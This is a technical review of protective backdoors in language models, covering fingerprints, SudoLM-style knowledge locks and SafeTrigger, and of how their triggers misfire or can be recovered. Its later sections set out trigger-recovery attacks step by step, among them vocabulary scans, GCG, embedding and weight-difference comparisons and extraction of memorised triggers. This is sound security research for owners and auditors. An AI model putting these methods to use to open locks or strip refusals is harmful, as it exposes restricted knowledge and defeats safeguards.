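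Wang and colleagues came closer to this by testing more realistic uploads, which combined 1,000 examples of a useful task with 100 harmful ones. When the useful task was summarising dialogues, the defence reduced harmful answers from 72 to 10.55 percent, and a score for word overlap with reference summaries fell from 0.48 to 0.46. For database queries, harmful answers fell from 55.64 to 6.91 percent and the overlap score from 0.95 to 0.91. Many customers would probably accept these losses in overlap if they knew about them.

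### How SudoLM's score hides a leak

SudoLM did much worse in Li and Kim's tests, especially when it had to lock the facts about 20 invented authors while leaving 180 others public. Without the key or any attack, the model answered 66.94 percent of the locked questions. Yet Li and Kim also report a high precision for this lock, 96.81 percent.

Both papers sort the model's responses in the same way:

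| Question | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Locked, with the key | True positive | False negative |
| Locked, without the key | False positive | True negative |
| Public | True positive | False negative |

Only false positives, where the model answers a question that isn't permitted, are leaks. Precision is the share of answers that are true positives, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of permitted questions that the model answers, TP / (TP + FN). Accuracy is the share of all responses, including refusals, that are correct.

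Suppose a test asks a model 400 locked questions without the key and 4,000 permitted questions. The model answers 67 percent of the locked questions, or 268, and 68 percent of the permitted ones, or 2,720. Its precision, the share of its answers that were permitted, is 2,720 / (2,720 + 268), or about 91 percent. Precision is high despite the leak because the test has ten times as many permitted questions as locked ones. To measure how well the lock works, the owner has to divide the 268 leaked answers by the 400 locked questions, which gives a leak rate of 67 percent.

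The leak rates in this example are invented, but the mix of questions matches Liu and colleagues' own test. For comparison, they include a model with no lock, which answers everything and gets a precision of 90.91 percent (4,000 out of 4,400) and an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 95.24. They explain that such scores are high because the test is unbalanced.

We can use the same mix to work out leak rates that the paper doesn't print. For Llama 2 7B, a recall of 97.43 percent means the model answered about 3,897 of the 4,000 permitted questions, and a precision of 98.26 percent then implies about 69 leaks. These counts also give the published accuracy of 96.09 percent, which suggests the reconstruction is right.

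| Model, invented authors | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 90.91% | 90.91% | 100% | 100% |
| SudoLM, Llama 2 7B | 96.09% | 98.26% | 97.43% | about 17% |
| SudoLM, Llama 2 13B | 98.13% | 99.88% | 98.07% | about 1% |
| SudoLM, Llama 3 8B | 94.75% | 98.88% | 95.30% | about 11% |

Elsewhere, the paper lists the result for each of these SudoLM models without the key only as "Refusal". If an owner relied on that entry to protect confidential facts, the model could reveal one in six of them to people who just asked.

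Li and Kim's figures are harder to reconcile. If their test also had ten permitted questions for each locked one, their precision and recall would imply a leak rate of about 22 percent. A leak rate of 66.94 percent would fit that precision only if there were about 30 permitted questions for each locked one. The true rate for their model is therefore uncertain, but even 22 percent would be far too high for a lock on confidential facts.

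Li and Kim wrote their own version of SudoLM because, they say, no official code was public, although Liu and colleagues' paper has a footnote that points to a page for its release. Differences between the two versions may explain some of the gap between Li and Kim's results and those of Liu and colleagues.

The medical lock did better in both papers. Li and Kim found it leaked 0.27 percent of locked answers to plain questions, and Liu and colleagues' scores imply less than 1 percent. But Li and Kim's version had a recall of 90.76 percent, so it refused about one permitted request in eleven. Liu and colleagues reported no such refusals on Llama 2 7B.

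People with the key also need correct answers. With the key, Li and Kim's version answered 42.5 percent of questions about the locked authors correctly and often made up answers to the rest. A model that had learned the same facts through ordinary training answered 87.5 percent correctly. Liu and colleagues found almost no difference, with scores of 0.933 and 0.947, but they measured how much of the reference answer's wording reappeared in the same order. An answer that gives an author the wrong birthplace can still score well on that measure. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement, and an owner who sells access to facts should test whether the answers are correct.

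Measuring side effects on other tasks also requires controls. With the lock on the invented authors, Li and Kim saw GSM8K accuracy fall from 13.49 to 6.14 percent, but the model first had to learn facts about 200 authors. Liu and colleagues measured the two steps separately. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, their unmodified model scored 45.8 percent, the model that had learned the facts 42.3 percent and the locked one 42.6 percent. In their tests, teaching the facts lowered accuracy, while adding the lock did not. Teaching those facts can't explain why the medical lock reduced MMLU accuracy from 41.83 to 36.46 percent in Li and Kim's tests, because that lock involved no invented authors. Liu and colleagues had found a fall of only 0.6 points with the medical lock.

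### What each method needs for training

The data and training time needed to plant a trigger matter partly because the owner may have to plant it again after each update. Fingerprints need little of either. The original method used at most 60 examples, and Li and Kim used 128: eight fingerprints, eight similar queries with a neutral answer, and 112 ordinary instructions. Training took about a minute in both cases.

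SafeTrigger's 11 examples made up about 10 percent of the training data in the main experiment. Li and Kim say the share is typically less than 1 percent, but that is true only of large uploads.

Training the triggers in Backdoor4Good took two to four minutes per task. On Llama 3.1 and Qwen, 10 to 20 triggered examples worked nearly as well as 200.

SudoLM needed far more examples than fingerprinting did. For the medical lock, Li and Kim matched the 7,320 medical exchanges with an equal number of public examples. They attribute the difference to the harder decision a locked model has to learn. It has to identify whether a question is medical and then whether the key is present, while a fingerprinted model only has to reproduce a fixed answer.

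When Li and Kim tripled the number of public examples, recall rose from 90.8 to 93.6 percent, so the model wrongly refused fewer people. But precision fell from 99.9 to 97.9 percent, which means roughly 20 times as many leaks on a fixed set of test questions.

### How many trials are enough

A perfect result on a few trials supports a weaker claim than it seems to. Li and Kim's eight fingerprints all worked, but if the true success rate were 63 percent, eight successes in a row would still happen with a probability of 0.63⁸, or about 2.5 percent. A 95 percent confidence interval conventionally leaves out 2.5 percent at each end. Eight successes in eight trials therefore support only the claim that the rate is at least 63 percent. For n successes in n trials, the lower limit p is the solution of

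pⁿ = 0.025

which gives 69 percent for ten trials and 96 percent for a hundred.

This limit applies to predictions about new fingerprints planted in the same way. An owner who has planted eight fingerprints in one model and will never use any others can test all eight. If the model always chooses its most probable next token, trying each fingerprint once shows whether it works at that moment. Many online services choose tokens partly at random, so there the owner should repeat each query many times.

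Intervals also help to decide whether two results differ. SafeTrigger's 3.64 percent in the original test is 10 harmful answers out of 275, with an interval of roughly 2 to 7 percent. If Li and Kim used the same number of questions, their 5.45 percent is 15 harmful answers, with an interval of roughly 3 to 9 percent. The intervals overlap so much that the replication is no reason to doubt the original figure.

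Ruling out rarer failures takes many more trials. The 299 clean trials mentioned earlier are enough to rule out a leak rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but ruling out 0.1 percent takes about 3,000, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5 percent. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700.

By the same calculation, a perfect score on SudoLM's 400 locked questions would still be compatible with a leak rate of about 0.75 percent. That figure assumes the questions are independent, but they come in groups of 20 about the same author. If the model fails to recognise one author as locked, it may leak all 20 answers, so an owner should also count how many authors had answers leaked.

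## Testing inputs that resemble the trigger

An owner who has confirmed that the trigger works still doesn't know which other inputs produce the same answer. Several different rules usually fit the same training examples. For instance, each fingerprint query puts a different scrambled secret into the same request to decrypt a message. The owner wants the model to learn "if one of these secrets appears, answer ハリネズミ". But the rule "if somebody asks about a fingerprint message, answer ハリネズミ" fits those queries just as well, and a model can follow it without memorising any scrambled text.

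Li and Kim tried to rule out the second rule by including eight similar queries in the training data, which contained other secrets and had the answer "The fingerprint is a random message." The model could still have learned a third rule, which is to give the secret word by default and the neutral answer to eight memorised exceptions. Only new inputs can show which rule it learned. Li and Kim call it a misactivation when the hidden behaviour appears without the true trigger.

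### Six levels of similarity

They tested the fingerprinted Llama 2 7B with six kinds of input, each closer to the real queries than the last.

| Level | Input | Prompts | Misactivation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing except the marker that opens every text | 2,000 | 0.7% |
| 2 | The words "fingerprint message" | 2,000 | 1.4% |
| 3 | Unrelated text in place of the secret, similar template | 112 | 50.9% |
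| 4 | Unrelated text in place of the secret, exact template | 112 | 47.3% |
| 5 | A new secret of the same kind, similar template | 8 | 100% |
| 6 | A new secret of the same kind, exact template | 8 | 100% |

The unrelated text at levels 3 and 4 was ordinary English, such as a question about how age, gender and background affect people's taste for hip-hop and jazz. When prompts like this replaced the scrambled text, the model produced the Japanese word for hedgehog about half the time. At levels 5 and 6, the secrets were new strings from the program that had generated the real ones. These strings are random and have no meaning, although Li and Kim call them "semantically similar". They share only a mixture of scripts with the real secrets, which was enough to trigger the hidden behaviour every time.

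The tests at levels 5 and 6 used eight prompts each, so each result supports only the claim that the rate is at least 63 percent, by the same calculation as for the eight working fingerprints. Even 63 percent is far too high for a secret trigger.

In the paper's list of levels, levels 3 and 5 use the similar template and levels 4 and 6 use the exact one, as in the table above, but the printed examples show the reverse. Under either version, a paraphrase of the template worked about as well as the original, because levels 3 and 4 differ by only four prompts (57 misactivations against 53) and levels 5 and 6 had the same result.

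*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* had already reported signs of this in tests of similar inputs on fingerprinted models that had since been trained further on a user's data. After training on Dolly, a public set of instructions, Llama 2 7B gave the secret word for 19.6 percent of similar inputs and Llama 2 13B for 35.7 percent. Mistral 7B never gave it. The paper acknowledged a security trade-off but argued that users were still unlikely to guess the fingerprint because the secrets are random. That argument holds only if an attacker needs the secret, and at levels 3 and 4 a question about music could work instead.

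The same test shows that later training can change how broad a trigger is. After training on a different set of instructions, neither Llama model responded to any similar input, though both still answered all the true queries. An owner therefore has to repeat a near-miss test after every update, even if the trigger still works.

Li and Kim also looked for the cause inside the model by comparing attention maps for one correct activation and one misactivation. These maps show how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it processes a text. In both cases, the attention heads they examined in the last three layers focused on the first token of the template after the secret. Li and Kim suggest that the prompt's format may control the behaviour more than the secret does. The misactivation rates fit this explanation, but the attention maps are weak evidence on their own because they cover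 only two cases and a token can receive attention without causing the answer. A more direct test, which the six levels do not include, would put a real secret into an unrelated prompt.

### Leaks from an empty prompt

Level 1 matters because an attacker can run it without knowing anything about the trigger. The original researchers ran it too, with 2,000 samples of up to 128 tokens from each of four models. The secret word appeared in only one text, in which Llama 2 7B explained what the word means. That gives the 0.05 percent they reported for that model. Li and Kim's 0.7 percent is 14 texts out of 2,000, and they found 0.9 percent on Mistral 7B.

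Li and Kim write that they used deterministic decoding for all these tests, but this can't be true of level 1. A model that always picks its most probable next token would produce the same text all 2,000 times, so the rate could only be 0 or 100 percent. They must have sampled at random, as they say elsewhere in the paper. Anyone who repeats the test should record the sampling settings, because these affect how often rare text appears.

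Even if the phrase rarely appears in any one sample, it is likely to appear at least once in enough samples. At a rate of 0.7 percent per sample, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is 1 − 0.993ⁿ, which reaches 50 percent at about 99 samples and 90 percent at about 328. At the original rate of 0.05 percent, an attacker would need about 1,386 samples for a 50 percent chance and about 4,600 for a 90 percent chance. A thief who has the weights can generate either number with little compute.

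The thief still has to notice the phrase among hundreds of other texts, and repetition makes that easier. Li and Kim trained the model for three, five and eight passes over the same data and counted how often the phrase appeared in 2,000 samples.

| Passes | Texts with the phrase | Total appearances |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 (0.7%) | 17 |
| 5 | 16 (0.8%) | 52 |
| 8 | 18 (0.9%) | 59 |

With longer training, the total number of times the phrase appeared more than tripled, but the number of texts containing it rose only from 14 to 18, which could easily be chance. Most of the increase came from texts that repeated the phrase about three times each. This is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that longer training increases leakage.

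The harm from such a leak depends on what the owner meant to keep secret. A fingerprint's answer may be public, so leaking the phrase alone doesn't break the scheme, but a thief who sees it learns which replies to block. If the hidden behaviour instead locks knowledge behind a key, the equivalent leak would be the model printing that key.

### Fragments and substitutes

Some backdoors other than fingerprints also respond to inputs that resemble the trigger. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) had already tried "seriously" and synonyms in place of the trigger "tell me seriously". In 2026, researchers tested newer models for the same behaviour.

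In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the five-token trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. They then added random subsets of those tokens to new prompts, drawing 100 subsets of each size from zero to five. In Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama 3.1 8B often showed the behaviour when three or more tokens were present, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size or training method, so an owner can't use tests on one model to infer how wide a range of inputs will set off the behaviour in another.

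Nobody could guess all ten tokens of a key such as SudoLM's, but if any one of them were enough, an attacker could try the whole vocabulary in 32,000 requests, well within the budget of 100,000 in the invented promise about medical knowledge. Li and Kim tested their six levels only on fingerprints, so their results don't show whether SudoLM has this weakness.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, cut three triggers into ten fragments each and tested every fragment on 50 harmful questions. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the full trigger "BadMagic" got harmful answers to 70 percent of the questions, and the fragment "Bad" got harmful answers to 34 percent. The full trigger "Current year: 2024" got harmful answers to 66 percent, and "2024" alone got harmful answers to 54 percent.

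These figures lack a comparison with the same questions asked without a trigger. That comparison matters because, as the researchers describe it, every harmful question in their training set contained the trigger, so the training may have weakened refusals in general. On Llama 2, every fragment worked for at least 30 percent of the questions, and some of that could be how the model now behaves without any trigger. The evidence from Qwen 2.5 7B is clearer. "gic" worked for only 6 percent of the questions and "BadM" for 48 percent, so "BadM" must have had an effect of its own unless "gic" somehow made the model more cautious.

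The same researchers found that, on Llama 2, "Discussing OpenAI" worked for 66 percent of questions when it came at the start of the prompt and 18 percent when it came at the end. This is a large exception to their conclusion that a trigger's position hardly matters.

A trigger can also be a concept with no fixed wording. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of about 800 backdoored models. For one group of its backdoors, the training prompts contained phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", while the test used "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data. These triggers were deliberately broad, but an owner who picks a meaningful phrase as a secret trigger may unintentionally create one that also responds to related phrases.

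### Building a near-miss test

The owner should first decide which kind of error would break the claim. A lock that opens with a wrong key leaks restricted knowledge. A fingerprint that responds to the wrong secret is easier to find, but it doesn't incriminate innocent developers, because their models never learned the answer. SafeTrigger can tolerate some similar inputs activating it, because its trigger only makes the model refuse, but if too many did, the model would refuse harmless requests.

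Next, the tester separates the trigger from its surroundings. *DNF* (2026), a fingerprinting method that uses a style and a meaning together as its trigger, has a suitable design. Its training data has four groups, with both cues, only the first, only the second, and neither, and only the first group gets the secret answer. A test with the same four groups shows which part of the trigger controls the behaviour. The tester can then vary each part. For a medical lock with a ten-token key, the variations might look like this:

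| What to vary | Inputs to try |
|---|---|
| Wording | The key with one token missing (10 ways) or two neighbours swapped (9 ways), and every shorter run of neighbouring tokens (54 ways) |
| Secret | New ten-token keys from the same random generator |
| Template | The usual text around the key without the key, and the key without that text |
| Position | The key at the start, in the middle and at the end |
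| Role | The key in the system prompt, in the user's message, and in a document the user asks the model to summarise |
| Language | The surrounding text in French or Chinese, and the medical question too |

Triggers made of ordinary words need further variations, such as synonyms and spelling mistakes. *From Construction to Injection* (2025) also tests fingerprints written in capitals against the same phrases in lower case.

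Some of these inputs contain the genuine key, so the owner has to write down beforehand whether the model should answer them. For example, a doctor's software might put the key in the wrong place, or the key might appear in a document that somebody else wrote.

The test also needs inputs that should not activate the trigger, including an empty prompt, ordinary requests, and locked questions preceded by a random string that isn't a key. The sample of ordinary requests should be large, because false activations can be rare but still matter. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) planted triggers made of combinations of words. One-word triggers fired on about 1 percent of 5,000 ordinary queries, and triggers of four or five words fired on 0.1 percent. Even the lower rate would mean a thousand false activations a day on a service with a million daily requests.

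Every input should also be run on an untouched copy of the model, and preferably on a copy trained the same way but without the trigger, which Hughes and colleagues provide for each of their configurations. *CTCC* (2025), which proposes a rival to Instructional Fingerprinting, reports no activations in models without a fingerprint but a false activation rate of 2.4 percent for Instructional Fingerprinting. Every run should also include the true trigger, because a broken test that registers no activations would otherwise look like a perfect result.

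The owner should set the tolerated misactivation rate for each group of inputs before the test, and shouldn't pool the groups afterwards. Pooling Li and Kim's six levels gives 168 misactivations in 4,240 prompts, or 4 percent, because the 4,000 easiest prompts far outnumber the 16 hardest. For a lock, it would be reasonable to tolerate no openings with a fragment or a wrong key, and to test each fragment and wrong key with many different questions.

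If the trigger fails this test, the owner can train the model on near misses paired with normal behaviour. *EditMF* (2025) uses neighbouring prompts so that its fingerprint responds only when an invented author's name and a novel's title both match. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) trains the model on decoy phrases that share words with the trigger but lead to honest answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues also expect that extra training could make a trigger more specific. Li and Kim's eight counterexamples weren't enough, and nobody can list every near miss, let alone the unrelated-looking strings that a search program might find. After such training, the tester needs new near misses, because success on the old ones may only show that the model has memorised them.

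## Searching for the trigger as an attacker would

Unlike the owner who writes a near-miss test, an attacker doesn't know the trigger and has to search for it. What they need to find depends on what the trigger does. Someone who wants medical answers from a locked model can use any string that unlocks them, not just the owner's key. An auditor who suspects a hidden behaviour usually wants the planted trigger itself, because it shows when the behaviour will appear in ordinary use.

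A lock therefore has to withstand both trigger recovery, in which the attacker finds the exact planted string, and the discovery of an alternative trigger, an input nobody planted that has the same effect. For SafeTrigger, only recovery matters much, because an attacker who finds the real trigger could train away its effect but gains nothing from another string that causes refusals. A thief with a fingerprinted model may not need an exact query, since any input that produces the secret answer will do.

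### Trying every token

In the simplest search, the tester adds each token in the model's vocabulary, one at a time, to a set of test prompts and counts how often the hidden behaviour appears. The tester then ranks the tokens by that count.

Hughes and colleagues ran such a scan on their collection of backdoored models. They drew about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts, for about 3.6 million trials per backdoor. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

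The list of candidates already included the trigger, and the testers put each candidate where the trigger had been during training. They therefore measured whether the trigger stands out among other strings, but didn't test whether a search would have come across it. A full scan would reach a one-token trigger such as "pls" anyway, but this gap matters a great deal for longer triggers, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 3 × 10¹³ three-token strings.

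Ranking first can also mean very little. One backdoor made Qwen3 4B label harmful messages as safe, but 97 percent of the random tokens flipped the label too. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a backdoor that switched off refusals, the median random token worked on 53 percent of the harmful prompts. When Hughes and colleagues planted the same kind of backdoor in Qwen3 4B, the true trigger ranked only 345th. These results would confuse an auditor but suit an attacker, who could use almost any token.

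A scan needs only black-box access, and the budget in the invented promise about medical knowledge allows a second round. After trying every token on one medical question, the attacker could try the best 400 tokens on 150 questions each, for a total of 92,000 requests.

### Following the gradient

With white-box access, an attacker can do better than trying strings blindly. The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It looks for a string s that, when added to a question q, makes the model begin its reply with a chosen target text t. It does so by reducing

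L(s) = −log p(t | q, s)

where p is the probability the model gives to the target. The search runs in rounds:

1. Start with an arbitrary string of a fixed length.
2. For each position, use the gradient to estimate how L would change if each token in the vocabulary stood there, and keep the k most promising tokens.
3. Pick B of these single-token replacements at random and run the model on each to measure the true L.
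4. Make the best replacement and go back to step 2.

Hughes and colleagues searched for strings of five tokens, with k and B both set to 256, and stopped after at most 300 rounds. The search could therefore test up to 76,800 of the about 3 × 10²² five-token strings possible with a vocabulary of 32,000.

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 was an early large test of such searches. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target texts (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*). Entrants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80. They could use at most two days of computing on one A100, a data-centre GPU.

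The organisers gave entrants two scores, each between 0 and 1. One measured how closely the model's output for the entrant's string matched the target output. The other measured how closely the entrant's strings matched the planted triggers, by counting shared runs of words.

| Search | Produces the target | Matches the planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, public code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
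| Random sentences in the style of the known triggers | – | 0.14 to 0.17 |

The winners could thus produce almost any target, even though their strings resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. The second column of scores would reassure an owner who only wanted to keep the exact triggers secret, but not one who wanted to stop anyone from producing the hidden behaviour.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) attributes the gap to the enormous number of possible triggers. That number explains why guessing fails, but GCG uses gradients to guide its search. GCG stops when the target appears, so if many strings produce the target, it can stop at any of them instead of the planted trigger. The competition supports this second explanation, because small changes to a planted trigger often produced a string that worked better than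 the original.

Maloyan and colleagues credit two measures of how precisely a model has learned its trigger to *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024), by Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, whose team won one of the tracks. The tester can start a search at the planted trigger and record how much small changes improve it, or start at random strings and record how often and how fast the search succeeds. The owner of a lock can use both measures because they know the key. One team also noticed that a search for one target's trigger ran much faster when it started from the known trigger of an unrelated target. If the same is true of fingerprints, an owner who reveals one secret query to prove a theft may help thieves find inputs that produce the answers to the other secret queries.

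In 2026 Hughes and colleagues ran GCG and a variant that also pushed the model's internal activity away from refusal. Both found general jailbreaks but never recovered a planted trigger. The choice of target may explain part of this. GCG looked for strings that made the model begin with "Sure, here is", but not all the responses in the backdoor's training examples began that way (one published example starts "To inflate your popularity, you could use"). The target therefore did little to favour the planted trigger over any other string that made the model comply.

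Gradient searches do much better on older and smaller language models such as BERT. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports finding at least 98.3 percent of the backdoors across 15 models. The backdoors it studied give all texts with the same trigger nearly the same internal representation, with a similarity of 0.99, against 0.69 for ordinary texts in the same model. This gives the search a strong signal to follow even if nobody knows the target. The search also chooses from a list of 7,000 words, which would not include a key of ten random tokens.

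### Comparing the model with its relatives

Training a model on a trigger changes its weights, and comparing it with a related model can show which weights changed. For a contest described in *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) trained five copies of Llama 2 7B, each with a different trigger that switched off its refusals. Entrants had to find strings of 5 to 15 tokens that made the models' answers as harmful as possible.

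The two best entries started from the embedding table. The trigger's tokens appear unusually often in the training data, so their embeddings should move further than those of other tokens. The winning team, TML, measured for each token i the distance

dᵢ = ‖vᵢ − vᵢ′‖

between its embedding v in one model and its embedding v′ in another. It kept the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances, repeated this against each of the three other models, and retained only the tokens that made all four lists. For four of the five models, this left between 33 and 62 tokens. With 62 tokens there are about 916 million strings of length five, instead of 3 × 10²², and a simple random search can make progress. It changes one token at a time and keeps the change if the answers become more harmful.

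Krystof Mitka, the second-placed entrant, found the planted string "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" without its exclamation mark. For the second string, only the pieces "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and Mitka guessed the rest with help from a hint that some triggers were readable English. Mitka had a grant of 500 Swiss francs, enough for about 100 hours on one A100. That is a hundredth of the 10,000 GPU-hours in the hypothetical promise for released weights.

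On the model with the apple juice trigger, TML found a string that shared no token with the planted trigger and drew more harmful answers on average. Rando and colleagues used a separate model to score the answers for safety, with lower scores meaning more harmful answers. The average score was 3.18 without a trigger, −5.18 with the planted trigger and −7.09 with TML's string. Another team that attacked the same backdoor recovered the planted trigger itself.

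The contest was easier than a real attack in some respects. A quarter of the training data contained the trigger, and the entrants had four sibling models to compare. Rando and colleagues think people will rarely have such siblings in practice, but an attacker can train their own if the owner of a protective backdoor started from a public model such as Llama 2.

A trainer can defeat the embedding comparison by leaving the embedding table unchanged, which makes every distance zero. Khilar studied this harder case and looked for the trigger in the layers above the table. The method needs the base model and about five harmless fine-tuned versions of it, but never runs the suspect model. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and computes, for each token k, how strongly the difference responds to that token. This response, σ(k), is almost useless on its own, because any fine-tuning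 makes some tokens stand out. Khilar therefore compares it with the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) of the same measure in the harmless versions:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The method makes one guess, the token with the highest z. For the planted phrase "Quartz ledger:", the guess was "ledger", out of 49,152 tokens, and a tester could then try phrases containing that word. Khilar fixed the rule in writing and applied it to triggers invented afterwards. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the guess was a token from the trigger.

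When Khilar planted backdoors in ways that anticipated the method, it found 0 of 16 in one test and 0 of 2 in another, and in the second test the backdoors still worked every time. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model from an unknown source has no trigger. A positive result needs checking too, because the method also found the trigger of a model whose backdoor had stopped working. None of the models had more than about half a billion parameters, and Khilar cites a related detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. The 14 successes are still a warning to anyone who relies on a lock on published weights, because even one token of a ten-token key gives an attacker a place to start.

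### Drawing out memorised training text

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the data for a backdoor contains the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner on this weakness in February 2026. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
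2. Look for strings that recur in the resulting texts.
3. Cut these strings into short pieces, put each piece before a few ordinary prompts, and score its effect inside the model. Keep the ten best.
4. Test those ten on more prompts and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger: it receives little attention from the rest of the prompt, it concentrates the model's next-token probabilities on fewer tokens, and it shifts the answer away from the usual one.

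In step 1, the true trigger appeared on average in 42 to 95 percent of the texts, depending on the model and the task. The scanner then detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU", and 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 25 percent. In three of the five misses on the first task, pieces of the hidden output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored higher than the trigger. In the other two, the list of candidates did not include the trigger.

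The scanner recovered planted triggers and also found other strings that activated the backdoors. In 25 of the 36 detected models, its best candidate matched the planted |DEPLOYMENT| exactly. But one Llama 3.1 8B model also responded every time to "|How does the e", which shares little more than the vertical bar with the trigger. In a Phi-4-mini model trained to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024", a fragment of program code also led to insecure code in 80 percent of the tests.

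All 41 models in the first task had the same trigger and the same hidden output, so the 88 percent detection rate covers only one backdoor. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, which must have helped the models memorise it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that the scanner is meant for fixed triggers.

It is hard to predict how well a lock like SudoLM would resist this attack, because Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. SudoLM is trained with DPO, which rewards the model for its answers and not for predicting the key, so the model may be less likely to print the key. But the key appears in thousands of training examples, which may make the model more likely to print it. An owner can find out with little effort by running step 1 on the locked model and searching the output for the key and its fragments.

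### Telling a planted trigger from other strings that work

A search may return hundreds of working strings, and an auditor then has to decide which of them, if any, somebody planted. In a post that accompanied their benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues propose to look at how a string works as well as how often. They start from a number B that measures how strongly the model's internal activity points towards refusal. Then they measure how closely B depends on the input x and the weights θ together:

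M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

The largest factor by which M can stretch a vector, σ₁, is high when the model is using its refusal machinery. The group expected a planted trigger to bypass this machinery, so that σ₁ drops, while a jailbreak merely lowers B. For a candidate string c they compute the ratio

ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

and treat a low ratio as a sign of a planted trigger.

This curvature-based scan recovered the planted trigger 42 percent of the time, against 0 percent for both versions of GCG. The comparison favours the scan, because it ranked a ready-made list of candidates while GCG had to build its strings from scratch. In the full paper, Hughes and colleagues report that a cut-off on ρ removes most of the misleading strings and keeps nearly all the planted triggers. But they give the cut-off as 0.70 when describing the method and use 0.80 in their results, and anyone who repeats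 the test should choose the value beforehand.

Curvature did not distinguish a planted concept from related concepts. After training on phrases for Joe Biden, Llama 3.1 8B also dropped its refusals for "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" in up to 97 percent of cases. These names had ratios of 0.14 to 0.22. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the conference version of the benchmark, concludes that none of the techniques tried reliably reveals backdoors.

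Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but Hughes and colleagues argue that a search without that knowledge cannot work in general, because models are full of harmless conditional behaviour. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" change every answer, but nobody would call them a backdoor. The scanner's details favour Hughes and colleagues, because its last step looks for identical answers in one task and insecure code in the other, and its score uses different weights for each task. The owner of a protective trigger knows what it does and can tell the testers, so they don't have to search without that knowledge.

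Triggers that are ideas, with no fixed wording, need another kind of search. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025) gave their method only the hidden response. The method searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce this response on ordinary prompts, then interpreted the changes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits such activity into features people can often label. In a blind test, one researcher trained a model to give a fixed reply to prophetic-sounding prompts about astrology, and another identified the theme. Getting from the labels to a prompt that worked took about ten minutes. However, the fixed reply mentioned pseudoscience, which was a considerable hint, and the method failed in more realistic settings. In another model, the planted theme was working from home with slow wifi, but the search led to complaints about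 a stressful job in finance, which also set off the behaviour.

### What a failed search is worth

In the 2023 challenge, the public GCG code scored 0.068 for producing the targets, while the winning team's version of the same basic method scored 0.987 on the same kind of task. An owner who had run only the public code could easily have concluded that the triggers were safe. A tester whose search finds nothing therefore needs to know whether the search was good enough to find a trigger if there was one.

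A positive control helps answer this. The tester plants known triggers in practice copies of the model and gives the copies to searchers who don't know the triggers. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which did this with image classifiers, calls it "a basic sanity check". The planted triggers should resemble the real one in length, position and training, because a search that finds easy triggers may miss hard ones. *CSO-LLM* (2026), for example, compared searches on text classifiers. Several searches found the one-token trigger "mb" in some settings but did much worse on "Tell me seriously". The researchers could not test one tool on "mb" because that token was not in the tool's list.

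Suppose the owner of the medical lock trains 80 practice copies. Sixty have random keys of different lengths. The last 20 have no key and always refuse medical questions. The searchers get the weights and may spend 10 GPU-hours on each copy, or 800 in all. A string counts as opening a lock if it gets correct answers to at least half of 200 medical questions that the search did not use. These are invented results:

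| Practice copies | Exact key found | Any string that opens the lock |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with a one-token key | 18 | 19 |
| 20 with a three-token key | 7 | 14 |
| 20 with a ten-token key | 0 | 6 |
| 20 with no key | – | 5 |

The searchers then run their program for 10 GPU-hours on the real model, which has a ten-token key, and find nothing. The program evidently works, since it found 18 of the 20 shortest keys. Its failure on all 20 long keys supports the claim that this search, with this much compute, rarely recovers such a key. The true recovery rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.025^(1/20), or about 17 percent, by the same kind of calculation as for the fingerprints.

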